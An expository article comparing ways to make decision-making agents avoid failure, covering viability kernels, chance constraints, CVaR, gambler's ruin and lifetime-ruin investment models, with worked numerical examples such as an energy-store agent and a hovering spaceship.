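# Survival constraints and absorbing failure states compared with chance constraints and CVaR on return

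## Agents, returns and states that cannot be left

A survival constraint requires that an agent never enter a state of failure, such as death, bankruptcy or breakdown. The agent is whatever makes the decisions, such as an animal, a firm, a robot or a computer program. A designer who wants the agent to avoid disaster can instead tell it to maximize its chance of survival, or penalize it for dying. A chance constraint lets the agent pursue other goals as long as the probability of disaster stays below a chosen ceiling. A designer who cares mainly about results can leave death out of the instruction and have the agent maximize the average over the worst outcomes, which is called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR).

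These are separate mathematical problems, although all of them are ways of telling an agent to be careful. Two agents that follow different ones can behave quite differently, especially when failure is close or when an agent stops midway to reconsider its plan. The choice comes up in many fields. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) lists spacecraft that crash while docking, legged robots that fall, patients who die under treatment, investors who go bankrupt and power grids that black out.

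*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) points out that an animal has to keep internal variables such as hunger, core temperature and sodium within narrow bounds, and can do so only by acting on the world outside. A modeller could treat such a variable as a limit on the animal's state, because the animal dies if the variable goes too far, or as a source of reward, because the animal works for food. The standard theory lets the modeller decide what counts as reward, a choice that Yoshida and colleagues consider largely arbitrary. If energy matters only through reward, enough food can make up for some risk of starving, whereas a strict limit on the energy level rules out that trade-off.

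### Markov decision processes

The usual model for decisions of this kind is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step t, the agent is in a state Sₜ and picks an action Aₜ. It then receives a reward Rₜ₊₁, a single number, and moves at random to a next state Sₜ₊₁. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists five parts of the model: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching s′ from state s after action a, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

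"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, treats this as a requirement that the modeller include in the state everything about the past that affects the future. The chapter also counts whatever the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, including an animal's muscles and skeleton. By the same rule, an energy reserve is part of the environment's state even though it is inside the body.

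A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In its simplest form, it gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a | s). Ding distinguishes this Markov policy from a general policy, which may use the whole history of states, actions and rewards. A Markov policy is enough for the standard objective if the transition probabilities and rewards depend only on the present state and action and do not change over time. Other objectives can require the history, because two agents in the same state may have collected different total rewards on the way there.

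The return is the total reward from one run:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 1, the return is a plain sum of rewards, which suits runs of limited length. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, the return stays finite even if the run never ends. The return is random because the world is, so the standard objective is to maximise its expected value. The value function V(s) of a policy is the expected return when the agent starts in s and follows that policy. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) describes the search for the policy with the highest expected return as an instance of the older principle of maximum expected utility.

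The return has a convenient property. Take out the first reward, and what remains is γ times the return counted from the next step. Averaging both sides gives the Bellman equation:

V(s) = E[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) | Sₜ = s]

So the value of a state is the expected reward of the next step plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands. For the best policy, whose value function is V⋆, the equation includes a choice:

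V⋆(s) = maxₐ E[Rₜ₊₁ + γV⋆(Sₜ₊₁) | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a]

An agent that knows V⋆ only needs to look one step ahead, because V⋆ already accounts for everything that may follow. This works because a sum can be split into a present part and a future part, which is not true of every objective.

### States with no exit

An absorbing state is one that leads only to itself. In their textbook chapter, Sutton and Barto use it so that one formula for return covers both tasks that end and tasks that go on forever. Every finished run enters a state that yields zero reward from then on, so a run with rewards 1, 1, 1 and then endless zeros has the same return as a run that stopped after three steps. Entering this state usually doesn't matter, because the agent then starts a new game or a new trip through the maze. If the absorbing state is death, no new run follows, and the zeros represent the loss of all the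 reward the agent could have collected later.

Many textbook failures are milder. The chapter's best-known example is a robot that collects empty cans and runs on a battery with two charge levels, high and low. If it searches for cans while the charge is low, the battery may run flat. Somebody then rescues the robot, which loses 3 units of reward and continues with a full battery. It can make up the lost reward by collecting enough cans.

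Another of the chapter's examples is a cart that has to keep a hinged pole upright. The modeller can give +1 for every step until the pole falls, or −1 at each fall and 0 otherwise, with discounting so that later falls are penalised less. Both schemes reward keeping the pole up for as long as possible, because the task offers no other reward. When an agent can earn more by taking risks, the way the modeller scores failure affects which behaviour is rewarded.

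### The energy-store agent

A small example is enough to show this. The energy-store agent has an energy level of 0, 1, 2 and so on. At every level above 0 it chooses between two ways of feeding:

- **Steady** pays a reward of 1 and leaves energy unchanged.
- **Hunt** pays a reward of 3 and moves energy up by one with probability 0.9, or down by one with probability 0.1.

The agent dies when its energy reaches 0, an absorbing state with no further reward. A hunt gives a reward of 3 whether the agent's energy rises or falls, even if the hunt kills it.

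On average, a hunt yields three times as much as steady feeding and adds 0.8 units of energy. Its only drawback is that one hunt in ten fails. The agent can survive a few failures at energy 5 but none at energy 1.

For energy levels s of 1 or more, the Bellman equation for the best policy reads:

V⋆(s) = max{ 1 + γV⋆(s), 3 + γ[0.9V⋆(s+1) + 0.1V⋆(s−1)] }

The first entry is steady feeding and the second is hunting. If an agent always feeds steadily, the equation becomes V = 1 + γV, so V = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

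At s = 1 the second entry contains V⋆(0), the value of being dead, which the example's rules do not specify. It is 0 under the convention of zero reward after the end, but a modeller who wants to penalise death more can set it to −D, where D is the penalty. Kirk (2026), in *Continuation-Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure*, argues that any such value is added from outside the model, and that different values give different rankings of strategies even when behaviour before failure is identical. For example, in a run of a single undiscounted choice at energy 1, steady feeding is worth 1 and hunting is worth 3 − 0.1D, so hunting is better only if D is below 20.

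Kirk concludes that a sound ranking should not depend on D, and derives a rule that compares chances of survival first and rewards only when those chances are equal. Somebody who believes that a failure has a definite price, as the owner of an insured machine might, would not accept the premise behind this conclusion and would treat D as a quantity to estimate. But anyone who maximises expected return has to choose a value for D, since setting it to 0 is also a choice.

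### Five objectives

Let T be the step at which the agent first reaches energy 0, with T = ∞ if it never does. The five objectives for the energy-store agent are then:

| Objective | Formula | Numbers to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Never die | P(Sₜ ≠ 0 for every t) = 1 | none |
| Maximise the probability of survival | max P(T = ∞) | none |
| Maximise expected return with a death value | max E[G − γᵀD] | D, γ |
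| Maximise expected return subject to a chance constraint | max E[G] subject to P(T < ∞) ≤ δ | δ, γ |
| Maximise CVaR of return | max CVaR_α(G) | α, γ |

The first row is a requirement that many policies may meet. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) choose among these policies by maximizing expected return, subject to never entering the failure set. The second row does not involve reward. For a run of N steps, P(T > N) replaces P(T = ∞). In the third row, the penalty is applied at the moment of death, so discounting shrinks it more the later death occurs. CVaR, in the last row, is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes.

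### Conditions on states and criteria on return

"Never die" is a constraint on states, so one can check it at every step from the agent's current state, and a single failure violates it. CVaR of return depends only on the distribution of total return across runs.

Two runs of three steps, both starting from energy 1 and without discounting, can have the same return even though the agent dies in only one of them. In the first, the agent feeds steadily three times, collects 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and is alive at the end. In the second, it hunts, fails and dies at once, and collects 3 + 0 + 0 = 3. Expected return and CVaR do not distinguish these runs unless the modeller subtracts a penalty for death, whereas the first run satisfies the condition on states and the second violates it. In a long run, death does lower the return because rewards stop, but only by the amount the agent would have collected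 had it lived.

Survival also differs from return in that it is a product over steps rather than a sum. If each step is scored 1 when the agent is alive and 0 when it is dead, the product over the run is 1 only if the agent lived throughout. Both *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) and *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) write the probability of staying safe as the expected value of such a product. This expected value has its own step-by-step recursion, which multiplies where the Bellman equation for return adds.

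A chance constraint can limit the probability of death or the probability of a return below some figure. When it limits the probability of death, it matters a lot whether the limit applies to each step or to the whole run. An agent that accepts a 1 per cent chance of dying at every step has a chance of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of surviving a hundred steps. The two limits are equivalent only when the tolerated risk is zero, because a run in which every step is safe with probability one is itself safe with probability one.

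*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ways to write a safety constraint and how they relate. The whole-run chance constraint is among the hardest to handle directly, so researchers often replace it with a limit on the expected number of steps the agent spends in unsafe states. This replacement is safe because the expected number is never smaller than the probability of entering an unsafe state, but it can be far too strict when failure is absorbing. An agent that dies at the first of a hundred steps spends all hundred dead, so a limit of 0.05 on the expected number means that the probability of dying at the first step can be at most 0.0005.

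Kushwaha and colleagues describe a closer substitute, which assigns a cost of 1 only on entry into failure. Without discounting, the expected cost is exactly the probability of death. With γ = 0.99, a death at step 100 counts about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one, so discounting has the unintended effect of loosening the constraint on late deaths.

Despite translations like these, the five objectives cannot generally be reduced to a single reward function, as Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. Several rewards combine into one ordinary reward function only when the combination is a weighted sum. Maximising one reward while requiring another to reach a threshold is not a weighted sum, except in degenerate cases such as a threshold that every policy meets. An ordinary reward function also cannot express risk aversion, such as preferring a sure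 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, which is worth 5.5 on average.

Skalse and Abate, however, require a translation to preserve the ranking of all policies. If it had to preserve only the best policy, the problem would be trivial in many cases, because for any fixed policy that picks one definite action in each state, some reward function makes that policy optimal. They use the stricter test because a learning agent in a complicated environment rarely finds the best policy, so its behaviour depends on how the others are ranked. Because the theorem concerns the full ranking, it leaves open whether a penalty for death and a ban on death might still select the same best policy in a particular problem.

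A condition on states that only checks whether the agent has failed can miss a failure that has become unavoidable. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that has stumbled too far to recover but passes the check until it hits the ground. Massiani and colleagues make the general point that an agent that only avoids failure at the next step can reach a state where no action avoids it any longer. A useful check has to test whether the agent can still stay out of failure forever. The viability kernel is the set of states from which it can. Where the world is random, as it is for the energy-store agent, *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) requires that the agent be able to stay out of failure with probability one.

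## Survival as a condition on every state: viability theory

On one view, a plan that can lead to death is unacceptable however large its reward, and rewards matter only for choosing among the remaining plans. People who hold this view often start from living things. In *Design for a Brain*, the British psychiatrist Ashby (1952) looked for an objective difference between a live horse and a dead one, given that death destroys neither matter nor energy. He proposed that an animal stays alive only while certain variables, which he called essential variables, remain within limits that depend on its species. Blood pressure is an essential variable because a man soon dies if his systolic pressure drops from 120 mm of mercury to 30, whereas cutting his hair from four inches to one changes nothing important.

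Blood glucose is one of Ashby's examples. The tissues starve if the level falls below about 0.06 per cent, and other harm follows if it rises above about 0.18 per cent. When it falls to about 0.07 per cent, the adrenal glands release adrenaline and the liver turns its stores into glucose. This correction starts before the level reaches the lower limit, so it has some time to work.

Ashby admitted that no sharp line separates essential variables from the rest, and he needed only a rough order of importance. A rough order is not enough for a survival constraint, because the modeller has to decide for every state whether it counts as failure.

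Jean-Pierre Aubin began to develop a general theory of such limits in 1976. *Viability Theory* (Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre, 2011) applies it to landing aircraft, steering robots and managing renewable resources. The modeller specifies the states in which a system must always remain, then works out which of those states allow it to do so. This doesn't require a reward. To choose among the plans that keep the system going, Aubin and colleagues use an inertia principle, which changes the controls only when survival is at stake.

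### The viability kernel and viable actions

Suppose first that nothing is random, so that action a in state s always leads to the same next state f(s, a). The viability kernel K is the largest set of non-failed states in which every state has an action that leads back into the set. An agent that starts in K can stay there forever by choosing such an action at every step. A largest set exists because the union of all sets with this property also has it, as *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) notes. An action a is viable in state s if f(s, a) is in K.

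Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019), in *A Learnable Safety Measure*, illustrate these definitions with a spaceship that hovers above the ground. It has five states, and at each step it can fire its thrusters at one of two levels or fall. Gravity is stronger near the ground.

| State | Situation |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Viable |
| 3 | Viable, but only one action is safe |
| 4 | Still in the air, but a crash is unavoidable |
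| 5 | Crashed |

The kernel is {1, 2, 3}. A pilot who checks only that the next state is not a crash would accept a move into state 4, from which no sequence of actions can save the ship. In state 3, the ship can no longer climb back to states 1 and 2, so the only safe action is to stay in state 3.

Heim and colleagues measure how safe a state is by its number of viable actions. This is more informative than classifying the state as viable or not, but it covers only the present choice. A state with three viable actions offers little protection if all three lead to a state with only one viable action.

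If there are finitely many states, the pilot only has to look a limited number of steps ahead. Suppose that n states are neither failed nor viable. An agent moving through them can never visit the same state twice, because it could then repeat the loop forever, which would make the state viable. An agent that starts in one of these states therefore fails within n steps.

Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) point out in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* that a designer who knows the viable actions does not need to look ahead. An agent that starts in the viability kernel and takes only viable actions never fails, but a single non-viable action takes it to a state from which it must eventually fail. The designer can therefore replace the requirement that the agent survive the whole run with a list of permitted actions for each state.

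The list does not have to be accurate everywhere. If the designer wants to change an existing policy as little as possible, the list must include the viable action nearest to the policy's choice in each state and exclude any non-viable action that is at least as near. Errors about more distant actions do no harm, since the agent would never choose them.

Once the list is in place, maximising expected return is an ordinary Markov decision process with fewer states and actions, as Massiani and colleagues observe in *Safe Value Functions*. The Bellman equation still applies, and a plan that is best at the start is still best when the agent reconsiders it later.

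### Trimming the set until nothing changes

Heim and Spröwitz (2018), in *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, compute the kernel by working backwards from failure:

1. List every pair of a state and an action that does not lead straight to failure.
2. Keep the states that still have at least one action on the list.
3. Strike out every pair that leads to a state outside the kept set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no more states drop out.

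For the spaceship, every action in state 4 leads to the crash, so state 4 has no actions on the list and drops out. The next pass removes any action that leads to state 4. States 1, 2 and 3 each still have at least one action, so the procedure stops.

The same procedure in symbols starts with K₀, the set of all non-failed states, and repeats

Kₖ₊₁ = { s in Kₖ : f(s, a) is in Kₖ for some action a }

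Each set Kₖ, called a finite-horizon kernel, contains the states from which the agent can survive at least k more steps. These sets can only shrink as k grows, so stopping the computation early may give a set that is too large. From the extra states, the agent can survive at least k more steps but will eventually fail.

Heim and Spröwitz applied the procedure to two simple models of a running robot, one with a straight springy leg and one with a jointed leg. The state is the height of the body at the top of each hop, scaled by its energy, and the action is the angle at which the leg lands. Both robots had the same kernel, but the jointed leg had many more viable actions, which leaves more room for error in the controller. Nearly every action that avoided an immediate fall was also viable, so checking only the next step would have been almost enough for these robots. The kernel adds more for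 systems that can go on longer after failure has become inevitable.

The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of state variables. Heim and Spröwitz used a grid of 800 states by 800 actions, or 640,000 pairs. One more state variable at the same resolution would raise that to 512 million. Faster approximations exist for particular classes of system, but they generally reach only six to ten dimensions, which is one reason researchers try to learn kernels from data instead.

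### Survival when the world is random

To require survival with probability one when the next state is random, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, change the trimming rule:

Kₖ₊₁ = { s in Kₖ : P(S′ is in Kₖ | s, a) = 1 for some action a }

where S′ is the next state. A state now drops out if every action has some chance of leading outside the set, however small the chance. Aubin and colleagues also treat uncertainty without probabilities, where the agent has to survive whatever happens.

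When infinitely many actions are available, an agent may be able to survive any finite number of steps but not forever. Suppose an agent must pick a whole number n, lives for exactly n more steps and then dies. It can survive any finite number of steps by picking a large enough n, so its state belongs to every finite-horizon kernel, but no choice lets it live forever. Wang and Zhang prove that the finite-horizon kernels shrink to the true kernel under three conditions. The set of safe states must be closed, the set of actions must be compact (for actions described by finitely many numbers, closed and bounded), and the transition probabilities must vary continuously with the state and action. Compactness rules out the example. The set of actions that work for k steps shrinks as k grows, and compactness guarantees that at least one action belongs to all of these sets.

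A weaker requirement is survival with at least a chosen probability. Doyen and De Lara (2010), in *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming*, call this probability the confidence level β. Let Wₙ(s) be the highest probability of surviving n more steps from state s. It is 0 in every failed state and, with no steps to go, 1 in every other state. For a non-failed state, the rest follows backwards:

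Wₙ₊₁(s) = maxₐ E[Wₙ(S′) | s, a]

The kernel at confidence β for n steps is the set of states where Wₙ(s) is at least β. With β = 1, this is the finite-horizon kernel with survival guaranteed except on events of probability zero.

In Doyen and De Lara's example, an agent on a line must stay at −1, 0 or 1. At each step it has to move one place left or right. There is then a 1 per cent chance that a random push moves it one more place left, and the same chance that a push moves it one more place right. At either edge the agent can step back to the middle, and no push can then move it out of this range. From the middle it has to step to an edge, where a push in the same direction moves it out. The agent can therefore be certain of surviving one step only from −1 or 1, and it cannot be certain of surviving two steps from anywhere.

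The recursion gives a maximum probability of about 82 per cent of surviving 40 steps when starting from the middle. Doyen and De Lara report 67 per cent, but their transition matrix has the agent staying in the middle 98 per cent of the time, which their movement rule does not allow. With the corrected figures, all three positions belong to the 40-step kernel at 80 per cent confidence and none do at 90 per cent.

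### The energy-store agent under the constraint

Steady feeding never changes the energy-store agent's energy, so every living state is viable and the trimming stops at once. A hunt lowers energy by at most one unit, so both actions are viable at energy 2 and above. At energy 1, one hunt in ten would kill the agent, so only steady feeding is viable.

An agent at energy 1 therefore stays there forever, earning a reward of 1 per step, for a discounted return of 10 with γ = 0.9. At energy 2, it does best to keep hunting as long as its energy stays above 1. This gives an expected discounted return of about 28, even though one in nine agents that start at energy 2 will eventually fall to energy 1 and stay there.

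The gap between 10 and 28 shows how large a loss the constraint can cause. A successful hunt would take the agent from energy 1 to energy 2, and nine hunts in ten succeed. But the constraint would give the same answer if the reward for a hunt were a million, or if only one hunt in a million failed. Someone who thinks that no reward can compensate for death will regard this as the right result, but someone who accepts small risks of death for ordinary benefits, as people do when they drive to work, will not.

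The constraint also gives the agent no reason to build up a reserve. Energy 1 and energy 100 are equally viable, because steady feeding carries no risk in the model. The agent hunts at higher levels only because hunting yields more. Under Aubin's inertia principle, by contrast, an agent already feeding steadily would never switch, and one already hunting would continue until it reached energy 1.

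### Continuation before performance

Kirk's rule of comparing chances of survival before rewards, called the continuation–performance decomposition, ranks plans rather than excluding any. For each plan, Kirk lists the probabilities of surviving past each step:

C = (P(T > 1), P(T > 2), P(T > 3), …)

The better of two plans is the one with the higher number at the first place where their lists differ. If the lists are identical, the better plan is the one with the higher expected return, averaged only over runs in which the agent never fails. For the energy-store agent, this gives the same answer as the constraint, because a plan that never risks death has the list (1, 1, 1, …), which no other list can beat, and expected return decides among such plans.

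Kirk presents the priority of survival as a consequence of three requirements on any sound ranking:

- The ranking does not depend on the rewards that a modeller assigns to runs that end in failure.
- Two plans that both have some chance of surviving rank equally if their surviving runs follow the same probability distribution.
- Among plans with identical survival lists and some chance of surviving forever, the ranking follows expected return in the surviving runs.

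These three requirements do not give survival priority, so anyone who wants that priority has to assume it separately. A rule that ranked plans only by the expected return of their surviving runs would meet all three, even though it ignores how likely each plan is to survive. Kirk's own rule breaks the requirement about surviving runs, because it ranks the safer of two plans higher when their surviving runs are alike.

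Comparing the lists from the front also makes the rule short-sighted. Suppose an agent following plan A is certain to survive the first step and die at the second, while plan B carries a 0.1 per cent chance of death at the first step and none afterwards. A's list begins with 1 and B's with 0.999, so A ranks higher. This is the spaceship pilot's mistake of looking only one step ahead. Kirk allows other ways of comparing survival, and a rule that first compared the probability of never failing would choose B.

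### When no state is viable

The main objection to a strict survival constraint is that real agents can rarely be certain of surviving. If every action carries at least a 1 per cent risk of death, the agent's chance of surviving a hundred steps is at best the 37 per cent calculated earlier. The first pass then removes every state, and the kernel is empty. No plan satisfies the constraint, so the constraint gives the agent no guidance, even if some actions are far more dangerous than others.

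Even a one-in-a-million chance that steady feeding kills the energy-store agent would empty its kernel, which otherwise contains every living state. To rely on the constraint, a designer would have to know that some risks are exactly zero, and no finite record of safe operation can establish that.

An agent can be likely to survive even when the kernel is empty. Suppose the energy-store agent can only hunt. A long enough run of failed hunts would kill it from any energy level, so no state is viable. The trimming removes energy 1 on the first pass, energy 2 on the second, and never finishes. But most hunts succeed, and an agent that starts at energy 5 survives forever with probability 1 − (1/9)⁵, or about 99.998 per cent. Kirk claims that failure is certain whenever no plan guarantees survival, which overlooks this case.

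Defenders of the approach can instead require certain survival over only a limited number of steps. The agent that only hunts can meet this requirement, since at energy 11 it is certain to survive ten hunts. But if every action is risky, the kernel is empty even for a single step.

A probability threshold handles that case. If the risk of failure is exactly 1 per cent per step whatever the agent does, a designer who wants 90 per cent confidence of survival can have it for at most ten steps. Over an endless run, the probability of survival falls to zero, so no positive threshold can be met. The designer therefore has to choose a horizon as well as a threshold, whereas the strict constraint needed neither. Massiani and colleagues accept that their definition of safety does not suit a system with an empty kernel, and suggest limiting risk instead.

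Another reply is to drop the threshold and have the agent maximize its probability of survival. Inside a non-empty kernel, the agent must then choose viable actions, because any other action lowers the probability of surviving forever below one. If the kernel is empty, the agent can still prefer a 1 per cent risk of death to a 10 per cent risk.

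## Survival probability as the goal: ruin models

Insurers and gamblers have long tried to maximise their probability of survival. Failure for them means running out of money, so this is the same as minimising the ruin probability, the chance that they run out of money at any time or before a given date. Tian and Bai (2020), in *Minimizing the Ruin Probability under the Sparre Andersen Model*, trace the problem to the Swedish mathematician and actuary Harald Cramér.

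In Tian and Bai's model, an insurer collects premiums, pays claims and decides what share of each claim to pass on to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers. The reinsurer charges more than the insurer collects, so passing on every claim removes all risk but loses money. Suppose the insurer collects 1 a year, full reinsurance costs 1.2 a year, and the insurer wants to survive ten years. With a reserve of 2, it can pass on every claim and be certain to survive. With less than 2, it has to keep some of the claims and accept a chance of ruin.

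Like the insurer with enough reserves, the energy-store agent can always ensure its survival by never hunting at energy 1. An agent that cares only about survival has no reason to prefer one safe plan to another, however much their rewards differ. Truelove (1970), in *Betting Systems in Favorable Games*, dealt with a similar problem, in which a gambler can avoid ruin by not betting. Truelove made the gambler either pay a fee of $1 after each play or bet at least $1. The simplest change for the energy-store agent is to remove steady feeding, so that it always hunts.

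### Gambler's ruin

Let ψ(e) be the probability that this agent eventually dies, starting from energy e. After one hunt, it faces the same problem from one level higher or lower:

ψ(e) = 0.9ψ(e+1) + 0.1ψ(e−1), with ψ(0) = 1

Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, solves equations of this kind by looking for powers, ψ(e) = zᵉ. Substituting gives 0.9z² − z + 0.1 = 0, which has the roots 1 and 1/9, so every solution has the form A + B(1/9)ᵉ. Energy rises by 0.8 per hunt on average, and an agent with a very large store therefore almost never dies. That makes A equal to 0, and ψ(0) = 1 then makes B equal to 1:

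ψ(e) = (1/9)ᵉ

The agent's probability of dying is 11.1 per cent from energy 1, 1.2 per cent from energy 2 and 0.14 per cent from energy 3. Each extra unit of energy divides the risk by nine, so the agent has a reason to build up a reserve, which it did not have under the strict survival constraint. If half or more of the hunts failed, the agent would be certain to die eventually, however much energy it started with.

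### The adjustment coefficient

Insurance claims come in many sizes, and so might an animal's gains and losses. Actuaries handle this with a single number, the Cramér–Lundberg adjustment coefficient R (unrelated to the rewards R₁, R₂ and so on). Let X be the change in energy over one step. If X is positive on average but sometimes negative, and large losses are rare enough, R is the positive number that satisfies

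E[exp(−RX)] = 1

For a hunt, this means 0.9 exp(−R) + 0.1 exp(R) = 1. The positive solution is R = ln 9, or about 2.2, so exp(−Re) is again (1/9)ᵉ.

The two methods agree because R is defined so that the expected value of exp(−R × energy) stays constant from one hunt to the next. This value starts at exp(−Re). In the long run, the agent has either died with energy 0, which makes the expression 1, or built up an ever larger store, which makes the expression shrink to 0. The long-run expected value is therefore the probability of death, so that probability equals exp(−Re).

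When a loss can take the agent below zero, exp(−Re) is only an upper limit on the ruin probability (Lundberg's inequality). Suppose a failed hunt uses two units of energy instead of one. For an agent that starts with one unit, the inequality gives a limit of 39 per cent, while the true probability of death is 22 per cent.

The coefficient also ranks activities by how dangerous they are. Suppose the agent can also take a longer hunt, which gains three units of energy with probability 0.8 and loses one unit with probability 0.2. The average gain is 2.2 units, against 0.8 for the ordinary hunt. But its R is only about 1.6, and an agent that always chose it would have a 20 per cent chance of dying if it started at energy 1. To minimise ruin, the agent should choose the ordinary hunt at every energy level, even though its energy would grow more slowly.

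### The link to exponential utility

An agent could make the same choices without considering ruin if it maximised the expected value of an exponential utility function, −exp(−θ × energy), where θ measures its aversion to risk. If θ equals the R of the ordinary hunt, an ordinary hunt leaves expected utility unchanged. A longer hunt multiplies the average of exp(−θ × energy) by 1.8, which lowers expected utility, so the agent picks the ordinary hunt.

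Thomas Ferguson conjectured in 1965 that minimising the probability of ruin and maximising exponential utility are closely related in general. Sid Browne proved a version of this in 1995, in *Optimal Investment Policies for a Firm With a Random Risk Process*. In his model, a firm has a random cash flow it cannot control and can invest in one risky stock. If money earns no interest, the strategy that minimises the probability of ruin also maximises expected exponential utility at a fixed future date, for a suitable degree of risk aversion. Under this strategy, the firm keeps the same amount of money in the stock however rich it is.

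Browne also showed that the conjecture fails when money earns interest. A richer firm can then rely more on interest and needs to take less risk to avoid ruin, whereas an agent with exponential utility still ignores its wealth when deciding how much stock to hold. The two objectives therefore coincide only in special conditions, so giving an agent exponential utility is not a general way to make it avoid ruin.

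### A fund with fixed spending

*Survival and Growth with a Liability* (Browne 2011, first published in 1997) models an investor who must withdraw money at a constant rate c and can invest the rest in a riskless asset with interest rate r or in risky stocks. With a single stock, let μ be its average rate of return, or drift, and σ its volatility. An investor with wealth of at least c/r can cover the withdrawals with interest alone and never run out of money. No strategy guarantees survival from below this safe level, so it is the boundary of the viability kernel.

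Below the safe level, Browne's investor maximises the probability of reaching c/r before reaching zero. If the investor holds an amount π of stock, wealth w has an average rate of change of rw + (μ − r)π − c and a variance of σ²π² per year. Pestien and Sudderth proved in 1985 that, in problems of this type, the best strategy maximises the ratio of the average change to the variance. For small normally distributed steps, this ratio is half the adjustment coefficient, so the investor is choosing the highest possible R at each level of wealth. The result is

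π = 2(c − rw)/(μ − r)

This holding shrinks to zero as wealth nears c/r, so the investor approaches the safe level but never reaches it. Browne's problem therefore has no optimal strategy, although Browne found strategies that come arbitrarily close to optimal. These strategies require the investor to borrow when wealth is low.

In 2004, Virginia Young added the investor's mortality to the problem. Her investor is a retiree who minimises the probability of running out of money before dying. The retiree has a constant hazard rate of death λ, and hence an expected remaining life of 1/λ. Dying with any money left counts as success, whereas death is the failure for the energy-store agent.

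For wealth w below c/r, Young's solution is

ψ(w) = (1 − rw/c)ᵏ

π(w) = [(μ − r)/σ²] × [1/(k − 1)] × (c/r − w)

ψ(w) is the lowest possible ruin probability, and π(w) is the amount of stock that achieves it. The exponent k is the larger root of rk² − (r + λ + δ)k + λ = 0, where δ = ½((μ − r)/σ)². This stock holding is proportional to the gap between the retiree's wealth and the safe level, so it grows as wealth falls.

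Bayraktar and Young's *Minimizing the Lifetime Shortfall or Shortfall at Death* uses an example with r = 0.02, μ = 0.06, σ = 0.2, c = 1 and λ = 0.04. With these values, the retiree expects to live another 25 years and would be safe with 50 years' spending. The exponent k is about 3.41, and the retiree holds about 0.414 × (50 − w) in the risky asset.

| Wealth | Best stock holding | Ruin probability | Ruin probability with no stock |
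|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4.1 | 0.4% | 4% |
| 25 | 10.4 | 9% | 25% |
| 15 | 14.5 | 30% | 49% |
| 5 | 18.6 | 70% | 81% |

### Why a poor retiree borrows to invest

At wealth 25, the retiree keeps more than half of the money in the riskless asset. At wealth 5, the same retiree borrows 13.6 and holds 18.6 in stock, almost four times their wealth. The retiree borrows once wealth falls below about 14.6.

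A retiree with wealth 5 who holds no stock runs out of money in just over five years and has an 81 per cent chance of living that long, so avoiding risk probably leads to ruin. Borrowing to buy stock exposes the retiree to heavy losses, but under this objective, going broke next month is no worse than going broke in five years. It therefore makes sense to accept a larger chance of early ruin in return for a better chance of never running out.

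The retiree is still averse to fair bets, which leave wealth unchanged on average. Below the safe level, the ruin probability is a convex function of wealth, so such a bet would raise the probability of ruin. The retiree borrows to buy stock only because the stock's expected return exceeds the interest rate on the loan.

This result depends on fixed spending. *Minimizing the Probability of Lifetime Ruin under Borrowing Constraints* (Bayraktar and Young, 2006) also considers a retiree who spends a fixed proportion of wealth. This retiree's wealth never reaches zero, so ruin means falling to some positive level. If the proportion is 6 per cent a year and the other numbers stay the same, the retiree holds 44 per cent of wealth in stock at every level and does not borrow, even near ruin. The retiree behaves exactly like an investor who maximises expected discounted utility with constant relative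 risk aversion.

Bayraktar and Young favour minimising the probability of ruin partly because people may find a probability easier to understand than a utility function. But they doubt that any credible adviser would tell a poor client to borrow to buy stock. Mathematically, that advice follows if spending cannot fall, loans cost only 2 per cent and nothing matters except ruin. Few retirees meet any of these conditions, since most can cut their spending, would pay more than 2 per cent to borrow, and care how much debt they run up.

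### Bold play in unfavourable games

Casino bets lose money on average, so the retiree's reason for taking risks does not apply to a gambler. Suppose a gambler has $50, needs $100, and stops on reaching $100 or going broke. Each bet pays even money and wins with probability 18/38, like a bet on red in American roulette.

Siegrist compares timid play, betting $1 at a time, with bold play, betting everything or just enough to reach the target, whichever is less. Bold play succeeds here with probability 47 per cent, because a single bet decides the outcome. The gambler's ruin formula gives timid play a success probability of only 0.5 per cent.

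The difference comes from the total amount bet. The gambler loses an average of 2/38 of each dollar bet, and timid play takes an average of 940 one-dollar bets, while bold play takes a single $50 bet. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved in the 1960s that no strategy beats bold play when the odds are against the gambler. Siegrist shows that infinitely many other strategies do equally well.

If each bet instead won with probability 20/38, timid play would succeed 99.5 per cent of the time and bold play only 53 per cent. Siegrist proves that timid play is then the best strategy if the minimum bet is $1. With no minimum, the gambler could bring the probability of success arbitrarily close to one by making the bets small enough. Avoiding ruin therefore calls for large bets when the odds are unfavourable and small bets when they are favourable.

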